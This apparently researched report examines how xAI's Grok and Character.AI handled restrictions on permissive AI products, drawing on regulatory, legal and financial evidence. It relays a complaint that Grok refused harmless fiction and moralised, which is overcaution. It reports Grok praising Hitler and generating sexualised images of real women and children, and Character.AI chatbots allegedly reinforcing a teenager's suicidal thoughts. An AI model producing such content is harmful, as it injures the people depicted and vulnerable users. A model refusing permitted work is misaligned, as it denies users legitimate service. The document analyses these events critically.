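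The promise of an "anti-woke" chatbot did not noticeably delay the response to the Hitler posts. Within hours, xAI took Grok offline and announced a ban on hate speech. Few customers had subscribed because they wanted a chatbot that praised genocide. The fix seems to have lasted for Nazism, since Grok 4.3 condemned it in Timoneda's tests even when the user sympathised with it.

xAI's fix changed little beyond hate speech. The Decoder reported that the revised prompt still told Grok to assume bias in the media and to avoid simply echoing consensus views. xAI could have used the neutral version it already sold to businesses, so the technical expense of neutrality, *K* in the earlier model, was close to zero, and something else kept xAI from choosing it.

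The prompts may have come from fear of disappointing the supporters to whom Musk had promised an anti-woke chatbot, which would be a reversal cost. His response to Rozado's chart in 2023 suggests that he cared what they thought. But he also disliked many of the same answers they did, and Grok had called him the top spreader of misinformation on X. A founder who held his opinions but had never advertised them might have written the same prompts, though fewer people would have sent him screenshots of answers they wanted changed.

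## Grok's image tools and the restrictions of 2026

xAI's promise about images was easier to check than its promise about politics. Nobody could prove that Grok had become "woke", but anyone could see whether its "Spicy" mode still produced sexual pictures and videos. When xAI introduced the mode in 2025, the name told customers to expect sexual content. It did not tell them whether Grok would undress real people.

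### Spicy mode and one-click editing

In late December 2025 Musk announced another feature, which let X users edit any picture posted there with Grok in one click. The Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Grok floods X with sexualized images of women and children* (2026) dates the surge in the feature's use to 29 December. Users had Grok alter ordinary photographs of women and children to remove their clothing or put them in sexual poses. Grok posted many of the results on X, which xAI also owned, so the company both made and distributed the images.

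Kapoor (2026), in *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok*, attributes the images to Spicy mode, whereas the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, attributes the surge to one-click editing. This difference affects how much harder the promise could have made it to tighten restrictions. If one-click editing caused most of the harm, xAI could have withdrawn that feature, which was only days old, and kept Spicy mode, which it had been advertising for months.

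### Estimates of the scale

One researcher and two organisations counted the images. Genevieve Oh, who studies deepfakes, analysed what the Grok account posted to X over 24 hours and produced the figure of 6,700 images an hour that the attorneys general later cited. AI Forensics, a Paris nonprofit, examined more than 20,000 of Grok's images. The Center for Countering Digital Hate took a random sample of 20,000 from the 4.6 million that Grok's image feature produced between 29 December and 8 January. The Center used software to identify sexualised images, and people then checked those that seemed to show children.

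| Researcher | Sexualised images | Apparent minors |
|---|---|---|
| Genevieve Oh | 85% of images, about 6,700 an hour | – |
| AI Forensics | More than half showed people in "minimal attire" | 2% |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | 65% of images, about 3.0 million in 11 days | 0.5% of images, about 23,000 in 11 days |

The campaign group's total works out at about 11,400 sexualised images an hour, 70% more than Oh counted. The group and Oh studied different periods and used different definitions. The group counted any photorealistic person in underwear or swimwear, so its total of three million includes ordinary swimwear pictures. It did not have the users' requests or the original photographs, so it couldn't tell how many images showed real people, or how many of those people had consented.

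The estimate for children is less certain because the sample contained only 101 such images. Sampling error alone means the true figure could be from about 19,000 to 28,000. In *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, Vergnolle (2026) refers to "at least 23,000" images of child sexual abuse, but the group's figure is a central estimate, not a minimum, and includes pictures of children in swimwear or underwear that may not meet a legal definition of abuse material.

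These doubts do not change the overall picture. *Lawmakers and victims criticize the choice to limit Grok’s AI image generation* (Nolan, 2026) reports Oh's finding that the five other leading websites for sexual deepfakes averaged 79 new undressing images an hour. Grok's rate was about 85 times as high, a gap too wide for differences in definition to explain.

### The restrictions of January

On Friday 9 January, the Grok account announced that only paying subscribers could now generate or edit images, but TechSpot reported that the restriction applied only to requests made by replying publicly to Grok. Free users could still edit images elsewhere on X, and xAI had not changed the separate Grok app.

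The UK prime minister's spokesperson said that the paywall had turned making unlawful images into "a premium service". Henry Ajder, an expert on deepfakes, told Nolan that payment details were unlikely to identify offenders, because people can easily give false information or use temporary payment methods. He added that the paywall did not meaningfully limit the model itself. Ashley St Clair, a conservative commentator and the mother of one of Musk's children, was among the people whose photographs users had altered. She said that many of the accounts targeting her already belonged to verified users, so the new rule would not have stopped them.

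Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January, and Malaysia did so the next day. Ofcom, the UK's online safety regulator, opened an investigation on 12 January, and California's attorney general announced another on 14 January. Three Democratic senators had also asked Apple and Google to remove the X and Grok apps from their stores.

Later on 14 January, X announced two further restrictions. The Grok account would no longer edit pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothing such as bikinis for anyone, including subscribers, in any country. X also said it would stop users from generating images of real people in bikinis or underwear, but only in countries where such images were illegal. Elsewhere, subscribers could apparently still use Grok to generate a new picture of a real person in underwear, though not to edit an existing photograph in the same way.

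The announcement covered the Grok account and the version of Grok inside X but did not mention the separate app. Both customers who wanted the old freedom and people intent on abuse might therefore find more of it in the app.

X applied the block on generation in the UK, among other countries, because British law makes it a crime to create such images without consent. Ofcom (2026) called the changes "a welcome development" but kept its investigation open. According to TechSpot, The Verge soon found that free accounts in the UK could still produce sexualised edits of real women, despite xAI's stated policy.

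Musk treated the restrictions partly as a technical challenge and publicly asked whether anyone could break Grok's image moderation. He also said he knew of "literally zero" naked images of minors generated by Grok. The estimate of 23,000 includes children in swimwear and underwear, so it does not directly contradict him, but he addressed only the most extreme part of the complaint.

### Checks after the restrictions

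The Center for Countering Digital Hate's sample ends on 8 January, the day before the first restriction, so it can't show how much the restrictions helped. Later checks covered other things, so not all of them are evidence that Grok kept making the same images.

Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026) reports that in June, Wired found dozens of sexual deepfakes on Grok's own website, showing celebrities and an elected American official. xAI was still hosting such material five months after the January announcements, though some of it could have dated from before them. IBTimes UK reported that xAI removed the links Wired had found. To remove old images, a service must search what it already holds, because a new filter on requests does not find them.

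In September, the Canadian Centre for Child Protection said it had identified 65 cases in which Grok produced sexualised or exploitative images of children, including altered photographs of known abuse victims. All 65 dated from before X tightened its rules, according to PCWPlus' *Bármit is mond Elon Musk, az X-re átnevezett Twitteren még mindig vannak*, so they are evidence of the original harm, not of a failure of the restrictions. In the same month, an abuse survivor alleged that Grok had used photographs of her to make new illegal images (Robins-Early, 2026, *Child sexual abuse survivor alleges Elon Musk’s AI chatbot used photos*).

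Between January and June, The New York Times found more than 75 images on X that others had already flagged as showing child abuse. Some had collected hundreds of views before X removed them. This was a failure to moderate what people posted, a problem X would have even without an image generator. X said it had acted against 780,000 accounts in the previous month and sent 1.3 million images to the US clearing house for such reports during the year, leading to 543 arrests. Those figures show a great deal of enforcement, but not what share of the material X missed.

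The most direct evidence on the restrictions comes from Virginia, whose investigators tested Grok shortly before the state sued in November. They found its protections "inconsistent and ineffective", according to Le Fil IA's *Des États américains poursuivent SpaceX en justice à propos des deepfakes* (2026), which summarises a report by Wired. In the tests, Grok never prompted them to say whether an uploaded picture showed a real person or whether that person had consented. Virginia and Oregon say these results contradict assurances that a company official gave New York's city council in October. Virginia has an interest in making the product look bad, and a test designed to find failures doesn't measure how often they happen. But if Virginia's account is accurate, xAI still lacked a basic check on consent ten months after the scandal.

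### The regulators' cases

By early December 2026, none of the main regulators investigating Grok's images had reached a final decision. This weakened the pressure on xAI to tighten its restrictions further, because companies give less weight to a fine that may come years later than to customers they could lose this month.

Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. In February it decided that xAI fell outside its jurisdiction in the case, as Digital Policy Alert records, but it continued investigating the company that provides X. Katten's *Ofcom's investigations into AI platforms* explains that British law treats an AI image shared on a social network like any other post, but exempts some chatbots that interact only with their own user. The investigation therefore gave Musk's companies a stronger reason to restrict Grok on X than in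 the separate app.

Ofcom tested X and Grok with its own accounts in February and March. It found that some age-restricted pornography on X remained visible to users who had not proved they were adults, although this had no direct connection to the Grok scandal. X fixed the problem immediately. In October, Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) narrowed the case to X's duties on illegal content. Ofcom had not yet issued a provisional finding against X and planned another update before the end of the year.

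The European Commission ordered X on 8 January to preserve its documents about Grok. It was still investigating X in December under the Digital Services Act, an EU law that requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks they create. Vergnolle examined X's three annual risk reports and found that none assessed Grok. One report classified the spread of child sexual abuse material on X as a "low risk item". The Commission has fined X €120 million, but that fine was for the design of its blue checkmarks (Cook and Chan, 2026, *EU vows to defend its stand against X*). An EU ban on AI tools for undressing people took effect in the first week of December.

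French prosecutors have gone further against Musk personally. Police searched X's Paris office on 3 February in an inquiry into Grok's sexualised images, its Holocaust denial and X's promotion of extremist posts, according to Indonesia Tribune's *Police Raid X Offices in Paris, Summon Elon Musk* (2026). Musk did not attend questioning on 20 April. Reuters' *Paris public prosecutor opens judicial investigation into Elon Musk and X* (2026) reported that in May the prosecutor handed the case to investigating judges and asked them to place Musk, X's former chief executive Linda Yaccarino and the companies under formal investigation. In late August the head of the prosecutor's cybercrime section was still calling for Musk to be placed under formal investigation, according to Noude's *Elon Musk* (2026).

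Virginia and Oregon filed the first US state lawsuits over the images on 23 November, according to *Virginia and Oregon sue Musk's SpaceX over Grok's sexual deepfakes* (Stanciuc, 2026). They sued SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, because it had bought xAI in February. Virginia alleges that the companies misled residents about Grok's safeguards, according to *Virginia sues SpaceX, X and xAI over explicit, child exploitation deepfakes* (Blair and Lewis, 2026). On Virginia's theory, the company promised both fewer limits than its rivals and adequate protection, which were hard to reconcile.

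### Complaints from customers

Some customers thought xAI had restricted Grok too much. The FTC told Novak that it held 873 complaints mentioning Grok, and it released 153 of them, about 18%. Some complaints mentioned Grok only because the person had asked it whether a stranger was a scammer. Novak could not verify the complaints because the FTC had removed identifying details.

The phrase "bait and switch" appears often in customers' complaints. One customer in Minnesota had subscribed at a discounted price of $10 a month. Over the next few weeks, xAI reduced the number of videos the customer could make. In May 2026, it began blocking nearly every video request, including ones that exactly repeated earlier images and instructions. The customer had recently declined an offer to upgrade to a plan that normally cost $300 a month, and wondered how much worse the change would have felt after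 accepting it.

This complaint is evidence of anger at the tighter restrictions, but only weak evidence of a reversal cost. The customer objected to losing a service that had worked a few weeks earlier and did not mention Spicy mode or any promise of freedom. Prospect theory would predict the same reaction from someone who had never seen xAI's advertising. The customer also complained about usage limits and sales pressure as well as moderation, and a refund form can't show how much each contributed to the anger.

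A New Jersey user began writing fiction with Grok in late December. By May, the user said, Grok was refusing to write scenes in which a character planned a kidnapping, and it lectured the user about morality. The user saw this as censorship. If that account is accurate, someone with no interest in sexual images lost a harmless use of the product. xAI may have tightened Grok's rules on text as well as images, or a newer version of the model may have been more cautious.

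A complainant from Texas asked for "completely uncensored" sexual deepfakes while insisting that they never wanted to abuse anything. Losing a customer like this costs xAI money, but the January restrictions were meant to prevent such images. Another person complained that Grok had produced disturbing pictures without being asked, including one of a child being harmed. xAI was therefore receiving complaints that its filters blocked too much and too little, and both could be accurate.

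A subscriber in South Carolina accused xAI of false advertising, saying that the settings it offered for customising Grok's tone did not work. That promise had nothing to do with permissiveness. People clearly do hold xAI to its advertisements, but estimating the cost of a reversal would require knowing how many complaints cite an advertisement for *freedom*, and the FTC's total of 873 is not enough to tell.

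### Use of Grok before and after

Cancellations would be better evidence than complaints. One person told the FTC that a bank had refunded a Grok payment in full after finding "a mass cancellation", but gave no number. If many customers did leave, xAI's usage limits could have driven them away as easily as its filters.

Vergnolle cites the marketing firm First Page Sage's estimate of 83.5 million monthly users for the last quarter of 2025. The estimate is of uncertain quality and covers only the period before the restrictions. According to Le Fil IA, Musk boasted during the scandal that Grok was the top App Store app in one country after another. An app's rank reflects its current downloads, so the boast suggests that the scandal did not repel new users and may have attracted some. It is weak evidence of how many went on to pay.

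Even a full set of subscription figures would be hard to interpret. The paywall of 9 January gave people a reason to subscribe if they wanted to keep making images, and the block of 14 January then removed part of what they had just paid for. Indonesia and Malaysia cut off other users, whatever those users thought of the new rules. An analyst would have to compare subscribers who joined because of Spicy mode with those who joined for something else, such as coding, to isolate the effect of the promise.

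### Why the response was slow and partial

xAI had shown that it could act fast. In July 2025 it stopped Grok from posting text within hours of the messages praising Hitler. In the image scandal, 11 days passed between the surge and the paywall, and 16 between the surge and the block on editing. xAI had made permissive promises in both areas, so the mere existence of a promise can't explain the difference. Its promise about images was more specific, however, and sexual images had far more paying customers than Nazi propaganda did.

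The details of the restrictions fit the idea that xAI was trying to keep its promise, but they do not establish it. xAI exempted subscribers from the first restriction and blocked generation only where the law required it. This country-by-country approach matches a literal reading of "subject to the law" in xAI's launch notice, but a company that had promised nothing would do the same to keep a popular feature. The exemption for subscribers also lasted only five days for edits, which suggests that any obligation xAI felt to them was weak.

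The promise also didn't require xAI to keep allowing the most harmful uses. Spicy mode could have kept producing sexual images of invented adults while Grok refused to undress anyone in a photograph. Some subscribers would have called this censorship, but few could have said that xAI had sold them the right to undress strangers. The reversal cost of such a narrow restriction should therefore have been modest.

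Weak staffing better explains some of the failures. Vergnolle cites a Washington Post report, based on internal documents, that Grok's safety team had only two or three people for most of 2025. A team that small would struggle to test a new editing feature before its release, or to find every part of X where free users could still reach it after the paywall. X's failure to assess Grok in its risk reports also supports this explanation. Because the company had not studied the danger in advance, it had to design its restrictions during a scandal.

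xAI could have switched the tool off with little work, as Google had done with Gemini's, so a shortage of staff does not explain why xAI kept it running. The small team may also have been a choice. A company that advertises fewer limits than its rivals may see less reason to hire people who design them. If that happened at xAI, the promise had caused harm long before anyone tried to reverse it.

Revenue is a more convincing reason for keeping the tool available. Virginia and Oregon allege that the company chose weak safeguards to attract users to a product that lagged behind its competitors, and that Musk relied on Spicy mode to distinguish Grok from them. Vergnolle also links to a Le Monde report that French prosecutors suspected Musk of encouraging the controversy to raise X's value. These are accusations, but Musk's boast about the App Store shows he was at least watching Grok's popularity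 while the scandal grew.

A company that had never advertised Spicy mode would also lose money by restricting a popular image tool, so the lost income is mostly an ordinary cost of tightening restrictions. The promise also attracted customers who wanted sexual images, which makes its effect on revenue difficult to separate. One-click editing on X, though, was popular in large part because it was convenient and the audience was already there.

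Musk's views on responsibility offer another explanation. He said in January that people who used Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as people who uploaded it. In July xAI sued a South Carolina man it accused of using Grok to make child abuse material, its first such case (Stanciuc, *xAI's first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible*, 2026). When Virginia and Oregon sued SpaceX, the company replied that the users responsible had broken its terms and worked to get around its safeguards (Bearing Drift, *States Escalate AI Deepfake Crackdown as Oregon and Virginia Sue SpaceX*, 2026).

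By punishing offenders, a company that has promised a permissive tool can leave it open to everyone else. This approach also helps a defendant that wants a court to blame someone else. For victims, it is a poor substitute for blocking the images, because the company acts only after an image exists. The two states also allege that xAI sent tens of thousands of incomplete reports to the US clearing house for child exploitation, which could not act on 90% of them.

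The strongest evidence that permissiveness shaped xAI's safety work is a set of guidelines quoted in the two lawsuits. The guidelines allegedly told the model or its reviewers to "presume good faith" and not to assume that the words "teenage" and "girl" referred to a minor. Such instructions would weaken a filter regardless of how many people worked on it. The motive is still unclear, because whoever wrote them might have been protecting Grok's reputation for freedom, reducing false refusals or following Musk's preferences. Internal messages about why xAI adopted the guidelines, if they emerge in the lawsuits, could show whether anyone argued that customers had been promised a less restricted product.

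## Character.AI and the narrowing of open-ended chat

Character.AI never sold a "Spicy" mode, and it blocked sexual content from early on. Its users still protested against new filters in the spring of 2026 as bitterly as Grok's customers did, and the company filed for bankruptcy that October. Its history helps test whether an implied promise can hurt a company, and the court filings give more financial detail than is available for Replika or Grok.

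### What the company had offered

Noam Shazeer and his co-founder came from Google, where they had been frustrated by the company's reluctance to release the chatbot technology they worked on, according to a profile by Contrary Research. Musk made a similar complaint about cautious rivals. But the founders wanted to release a chatbot to the public, and they weren't proposing that it should answer whatever it was asked. Futurism recalls that their company's early slogan was about "personalized superintelligence". Neither their complaint nor the slogan promised customers that Character.AI would allow a particular conversation.

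The company had been open about restricting sexual content. Users who petitioned against the filter were asking for a freedom it had never offered them, whereas Replika's subscribers wanted back something they had paid for. The petition also shows that a product can attract people who want erotic role-play even when the company doesn't advertise it, so some of the self-selection that a permissive slogan causes can happen without one.

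Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) quotes state officials' allegation that the company presented its app as harmless entertainment "despite knowing that its chatbots posed serious safety risks". If the officials are right, the company explicitly promised safety rather than permissiveness, and its later restrictions were a belated attempt to keep that promise.

Users learned what the app allowed by using it, and some formed romantic relationships with their characters despite the filter. The company's chief executive, Colin Adams, told the bankruptcy court that active users spend an average of about 120 minutes a day on the app. At that rate, a user spends about 730 hours a year learning what a character will and won't do, and can form expectations mostly from this experience rather than from a slogan.

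An expectation like this is enough to make a restriction feel like a loss, as prospect theory predicts. It is less clear that the expectation amounts to a promise. If habit alone creates a promise, every company with satisfied customers has made one, and the idea explains nothing about permissive AI in particular. Character.AI is a stronger case than most because open-ended conversation was the whole product, so when the company ended it for one group of users, they lost nearly everything they had come for.

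### From warnings to a ban

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in 2024. Dupré's *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (2026) describes a mental breakdown closely tied to his sexual and romantic relationship with a Character.AI character. Setzer's mother sued the company that October. According to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026), her lawsuit alleges that the company's chatbots reinforced his suicidal thoughts, and it led several states to begin investigating.

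The company responded first by showing a suicide prevention line to users who mentioned self-harm, notifying people when they had been chatting for an hour, and changing its models so that minors would see less suggestive material. Some adults complained that rules written for children were making their stories bland. More parents sued in Texas that December, and the company introduced a separate model for teenagers. Teenagers could still talk to a character about almost anything for as long as they wanted.

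On 29 October 2025, Character.AI announced that it would remove open-ended chat for under-18s by 25 November. Until then it limited them to two hours of conversation a day, according to the research firm Sacra. They could still use characters to make videos and stories. The company cited news reports and questions from regulators, some about how open-ended chat might affect teenagers even when content filters worked perfectly.

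A year after the first lawsuit, Character.AI announced that it would remove minors' access to open-ended chat. xAI, which had advertised permissiveness, took 16 days to block edits of real people's photographs. Character.AI had made no explicit promise of permissiveness, but that clearly didn't make it quick. It had more to remove than xAI did, and its managers may have believed for much of that year that the milder measures would be enough. The removal also took longer than the announcement implied. According to *Character.ai loses $8m a month despite $2.5m in monthly ad sales* (Rijo, 2026), Adams's declaration describes several months of restrictions, beginning in October 2025, before the company eliminated minors' access.

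Of the company's 21.6 million American accounts, the attorneys general count 2.1 million, or 9.7%, that belonged to people who said they were minors. The true share was probably higher, because a child who typed in a false birth date counts as an adult. Rijo (2026) reports in *Character.ai faces 40 attorneys general over who can buy its users' chats* that the states fear the company has filed many children's data as adults' data. The figures also include long-abandoned accounts, so they don't show what share of regular users the ban affected.

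Some teenagers mourned their characters much as Replika's users had mourned theirs. Child-safety campaigners welcomed the ban but said children should never have had the feature. A lawyer for some of the families warned that suddenly cutting off young people who depended on a chatbot might harm them. The two-hour limit gave teenagers a few weeks to adjust, which Luka had not given Replika's users. Adults kept open-ended chat, though the age checks applied to them too.

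### The protests of 2026

In the spring of 2026 the company changed several other things within a few weeks. 404 Media's *‘Lobotomized’* lists new filters and age checks, heavy advertising, tighter usage limits for non-paying users and the promotion of a video feature. The company also replaced several models that users liked with a set called PipSqueak 2. The reporter had never seen a user base "so uniformly upset". Users had set up at least five Reddit forums to vent, resist the changes or look for alternatives.

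The complaints that 404 Media quotes are mostly about quality. In a feedback thread with about 1,000 comments, almost all negative, the most popular comment called the new model "way over dramatic". One user told the reporter that it felt "lobotomized", a word Replika's users had also used, but this user meant that the model seemed generic and tended to narrate action without taking much part in the dialogue. A cheaper model could cause that as easily as a safety rule could.

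Adams told the court that the company had cut its spending partly by adapting open-weight models instead of developing its own. Sacra dates that shift to after the founders left in 2024 and names Meta and DeepSeek among the suppliers. It is unclear whether the company introduced PipSqueak 2 to save money, but if it did, many of the angriest users were objecting to a cost-cutting measure.

404 Media blames the economics of AI for some of the changes and regulation for others. A user who left that spring had probably experienced both kinds. If the company had introduced the filters and the advertisements in different months, its own figures could have shown how many people each drove away. Posts with titles such as "Anybody else quitting?" can't show how many people left.

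### What the company told the bankruptcy court

Character Technologies, the company behind the app, filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026. It blamed "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds" in *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), a notice to its users. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) quotes a court application in which the company put more weight on money, saying that its high costs, "coupled with potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement", had contributed to its inability to generate enough cash. Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* reports debts of more than $50 million. In the notice and the quoted part of the application, the company does not blame customers who left because of filters or the ban on minors.

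The figures come from Adams's sworn declaration. He also works for the firm that was to advise the company on its finances, and he wrote the declaration to support the company's requests to the court, so he had a reason to present bankruptcy as unavoidable. The table combines figures from Rijo's account of the declaration with figures that Bot Mutiny took from 404 Media's account.

| Monthly amount | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
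|---|---|---|---|
| Subscription revenue | $0.6m (January) | – | $2.8m (August) |
| Advertising revenue | None | $0.5m (July) | $2.5m (August) |
| Computing costs | $13.8m | $10m | About $7.0m (average, January to August) |

In August 2026 the company took in $5.3 million and lost between $8 million and $9 million, so its costs were about $14 million. About half of that went to computing. Salaries and benefits averaged another $2.5 million a month over the first eight months of the year. That leaves roughly $4 million to $5 million for everything else, including lawyers and marketing.

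Character.AI's computing costs were a problem well before it restricted anyone's access. In 2024 it spent $13.8 million a month on computing, and it began that year with $0.6 million a month in subscription revenue. Koebler (2026), in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work*, reports that the company believes its legal costs contributed to the bankruptcy, but that the business would have been unsustainable even without them.

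### What the restrictions can explain

Subscription revenue reached its highest level, $2.8 million, in August 2026, nine months after the deadline for the ban on minors and a few months after the protests. This suggests that the restrictions did not drive away many paying customers. At the standard price of $9.99, that revenue is equivalent to about 280,000 subscriptions, twice the roughly 139,000 subscribers reported in December 2024. Revenue from all sources peaked in the same month.

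The growth doesn't prove that the restrictions didn't hurt the business. Adams attributes it to "increased marketing and other efforts", and the same marketing might have brought in more without the restrictions. The company was also showing more advertisements and had signed a new revenue-sharing deal with a large advertising provider in March 2026. But the figures do rule out the simplest account, that the company tightened its rules, lost customers and ran out of money.

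The restrictions also had too small an effect to explain the losses. If minors had brought in a tenth of revenue, roughly their declared share of accounts, keeping them would have raised August revenue from $5.3 million to about $5.9 million, and the company would still have lost around $8 million. If they had brought in a third, it would still have lost more than $5 million. Both estimates tend to overstate the ban's effect because they leave out the cost of serving those minors.

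That cost matters because the company lost money on the average user. Adams reported about 12 million monthly users, so the August revenue and the average computing bill work out to about 44 cents of income and 58 cents of computing per user. Subscribers bring in far more than the average, so losing them would hurt. But the company might have saved money whenever a user who never paid left, unless advertising to that user brought in more than the conversations cost to run. A loud protest led by free users could therefore do little financial harm.

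It's much less clear what happened to the number of users. PYMNTS's *Character.AI Explores Sale or New Funding Amid Rising Costs* reported 20 million monthly users as of February 2025, so Adams's 12 million looks like a 40% fall. If minors were about a tenth of the 20 million, the ban would explain 2 million of the 8 million lost. The rest could be adults who disliked the filters, the advertisements or the new models, or children who had claimed to be adults. The fall may also be partly due to different counting methods, since the attorneys general were still citing more than 20 million monthly users in October 2026. Rijo points out that it's unclear from the declaration whether the company counted its 12 million before or after it removed minors' access.

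The filings therefore do not show how much of the loss in users or revenue was due to the restrictions, the advertisements or the unpopular models. Separating these causes would require monthly figures for adults and for minors, with the date of each change marked.

Some of the unpopular changes helped Character.AI's finances. Monthly advertising revenue rose by $2 million over 13 months. Monthly computing costs fell by about $3 million between 2025 and 2026, partly because the company moved to open-weight models and cheaper chips. Together, the two were worth roughly $5 million a month. Users hated the results, but the company would have run out of money sooner without the changes.

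Legal risk probably hurt Character.AI more by deterring investors than through legal fees. Lawsuits and regulators scared investors away, according to Rijo. The company settled several families' lawsuits in January 2026, but Kentucky sued it that month, and in May Pennsylvania's medical board went to court over characters that claimed to be licensed professionals. 杨 (2026) reports in *Character.AI破产启示录* that none of 28 potential buyers would take on the whole company, partly because of the risk of fines and damages. Larger AI companies also lose money on their chatbots, but Koebler argues that they have survived by raising more cash or drawing on advertising profits. Character.AI could do neither. Many employees quit because they doubted the company would last.

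The lawsuits arose mainly from what the company had allowed before it tightened its rules, especially in conversations with minors. If it had ended open-ended chat for minors in 2023, it would have given up some growth but might have faced fewer claims and found investors more easily. The delay therefore probably cost Character.AI more than the restriction did. An implied promise may have contributed to the delay if managers feared a backlash from users who had grown used to open-ended chat. Neither Adams's figures nor the company's public explanations show evidence of that fear, and the company had an obvious reason to keep its teenage users anyway because it was trying to grow.

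### The sale

Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC won the bankruptcy auction for the company's app with a bid of more than $32 million in cash and other consideration, according to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) puts the cash portion at $24.7 million. The buyer had existed for less than three weeks and is backed by Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm. Disney separately won a non-exclusive licence to some of the company's intellectual property, along with certain legal claims, for $20 million.

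Investors had valued the company at $1 billion in 2023. PYMNTS calculated in 2025 that this valuation would be 33 times the company's annual revenue. The winning bid for the app was about half of its annual revenue at the August rate. Disney had already hired the previous chief executive and was recruiting most of the staff. *Disney Budgets $180M For Staff From Bankrupt Character.AI* (Lang, 2026) reports that Disney set aside nine times as much for the staff as it offered for the licence. The low price for the app does not show how much the restrictions reduced its value, because the buyer was also taking on a business that was losing millions of dollars a month and had lost most of its engineers.

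The restrictions may not outlast the sale. Forty attorneys general told the court in October that the limits on minors were voluntary and incomplete, and that a new owner could reverse them. They listed nine conditions for any sale, including effective age checks and the removal of characters posing as therapists, doctors and lawyers. In November, 42 attorneys general moved to block the sale over the privacy of children's data.

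The agreed terms exclude accounts belonging to under-18s from the sale, but the buyer will presumably still receive the accounts of children whom the company has mistaken for adults. The buyer says it will maintain the company's safety standards. The court is due to consider the sale on 7 and 8 December.

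## Investors, app stores, payment firms and governments as interested parties

Legal risk scared investors away from Character.AI, which gave the company another reason to restrict its product. Stakeholder lock-in creates the opposite pressure, because people who have planned around a company's promise resist when the company tries to withdraw it. A company that sells a permissive model may face both pressures, sometimes from the same party.

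### How early choices become hard to reverse

*Path dependence* means that an early choice can narrow later ones. The best-known example is the QWERTY keyboard, which has been standard for more than a century even though more efficient layouts exist. *Organizational Path Dependence* (Sydow, Schreyögg and Koch, 2009) applied the idea to single organisations and divided the process into three phases. In the first, an organisation has many options, though its habits and culture already rule some out. In the second, a decision starts a self-reinforcing process in which each repetition makes the next more attractive. In the third, the organisation is locked in and keeps repeating the pattern even when a better alternative appears.

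Suppose an AI company allows sexual images as an experiment. Customers who want such images subscribe, and the company spends their money on more tools for making them. Creators start to earn a living with those tools and bring their own audiences. Meanwhile, the company's staff get better at reducing refusals than at designing filters. Each step gives more people a reason to oppose a restriction, though nobody planned it.

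The self-reinforcing step is essential to the theory. Sydow and colleagues argue that if past spending alone created path dependence, every investment would create it. They also distinguish path dependence from *escalating commitment*, in which managers persist with a course that was failing from the start because they want to justify themselves or fear losing face. To an outsider, a founder who defends an uncensored chatbot out of pride may look much like one whose partners won't let him change it.

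Organisations also have a way out of lock-in that keyboard users lack, because a manager can order people to stop. Sydow and colleagues therefore treat organisational lock-in as a matter of degree, comparing it to a corridor that leaves some room to move. xAI had considerable freedom to act in July 2025, when it took Grok offline within hours of the Hitler posts.

### SpaceX's investors

SpaceX offered its shares to the public a few months after it bought xAI. US law requires a company doing this to disclose the risks to buyers. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) lists Grok's "Spicy" image mode and "Unhinged" voice mode among these risks. SpaceX warned that the modes could produce sexual images of people without their consent, provoke lawsuits, alienate advertisers and limit its ability to sell in some countries or through some partners.

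In the same document, SpaceX also warned that new laws might force it to restrict or discontinue features, "including less constrained modes", and that it could lose customers as a result. Investors therefore learned that they might lose money whether the company kept the permissive modes or removed them.

Such warnings are weak evidence of what SpaceX's managers expected, because companies must disclose possible risks and doing so helps protect them from later legal claims (Satter, Wang and Dastin, Reuters, April 2026). But SpaceX acknowledged that one of the risks, losing access to certain markets, had already occurred.

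The filing promotes Grok to investors as a "truth-seeking" model. Someone who bought shares for that reason could still want xAI to stop Grok from undressing strangers. SpaceX also earns most of its revenue from its satellite internet service, Starlink, which brought in nearly 70% of the total in 2025, while its AI business lost $6.4 billion that year and another $2.5 billion in the first quarter of 2026, according to Morningstar's *SpaceX’s IPO filing*.

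Even within the AI business, Grok may not be what most attracts investors. Gizmodo's *‘MechaHitler’ Is SpaceX’s Problem Now* reports that Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for computing power through May 2029. That is $15 billion a year, while SpaceX's total revenue in 2025 was $18.6 billion. An investor attracted by rockets, satellites and data centres has little reason to defend Grok's Spicy mode.

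Legal costs give investors a reason to oppose permissive AI. *SpaceX Listed Grok's 'Spicy' Mode as a Risk in Its IPO Filing* reports that as of December 2025 the company had set aside $530 million, about 3% of that year's revenue, for possible litigation losses. Only part of this was for complaints about Grok's sexualised images. In August 2026 SpaceX reported a litigation provision of $354 million, according to MLex's *SpaceX, xAI disclose $354 million in accruals for probable litigation losses* (2026). *SpaceX details $350 million in probable litigation losses over AI, privacy, IP* (Swift, 2026) describes legal costs from privacy and intellectual property disputes as well as deepfakes.

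Neither figure measures how much SpaceX expected Grok's images to cost. A company records this kind of provision only for probable losses that it can reasonably estimate, so the August figure leaves out claims that were still too uncertain. It also predates the suits that Virginia and Oregon filed in November. SpaceX may have paid some claims, so the fall from $530 million doesn't show that the Grok cases became less serious.

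Investors who want Grok to be more restricted have little power to insist on it. SpaceX's Class B shares carry ten votes each and its Class A shares one. Class B shares carried about 87% of the votes in October, based on the share counts in SpaceX's *Form 10-Q* (2026). Musk held 85.1% of the voting power before the public offering, and under the terms of the offering only Class B shareholders can remove him as chairman. Other shareholders can sell their shares but can't outvote him. At OpenAI, by contrast, investors were among those who objected to erotica before the company decided to shelve it.

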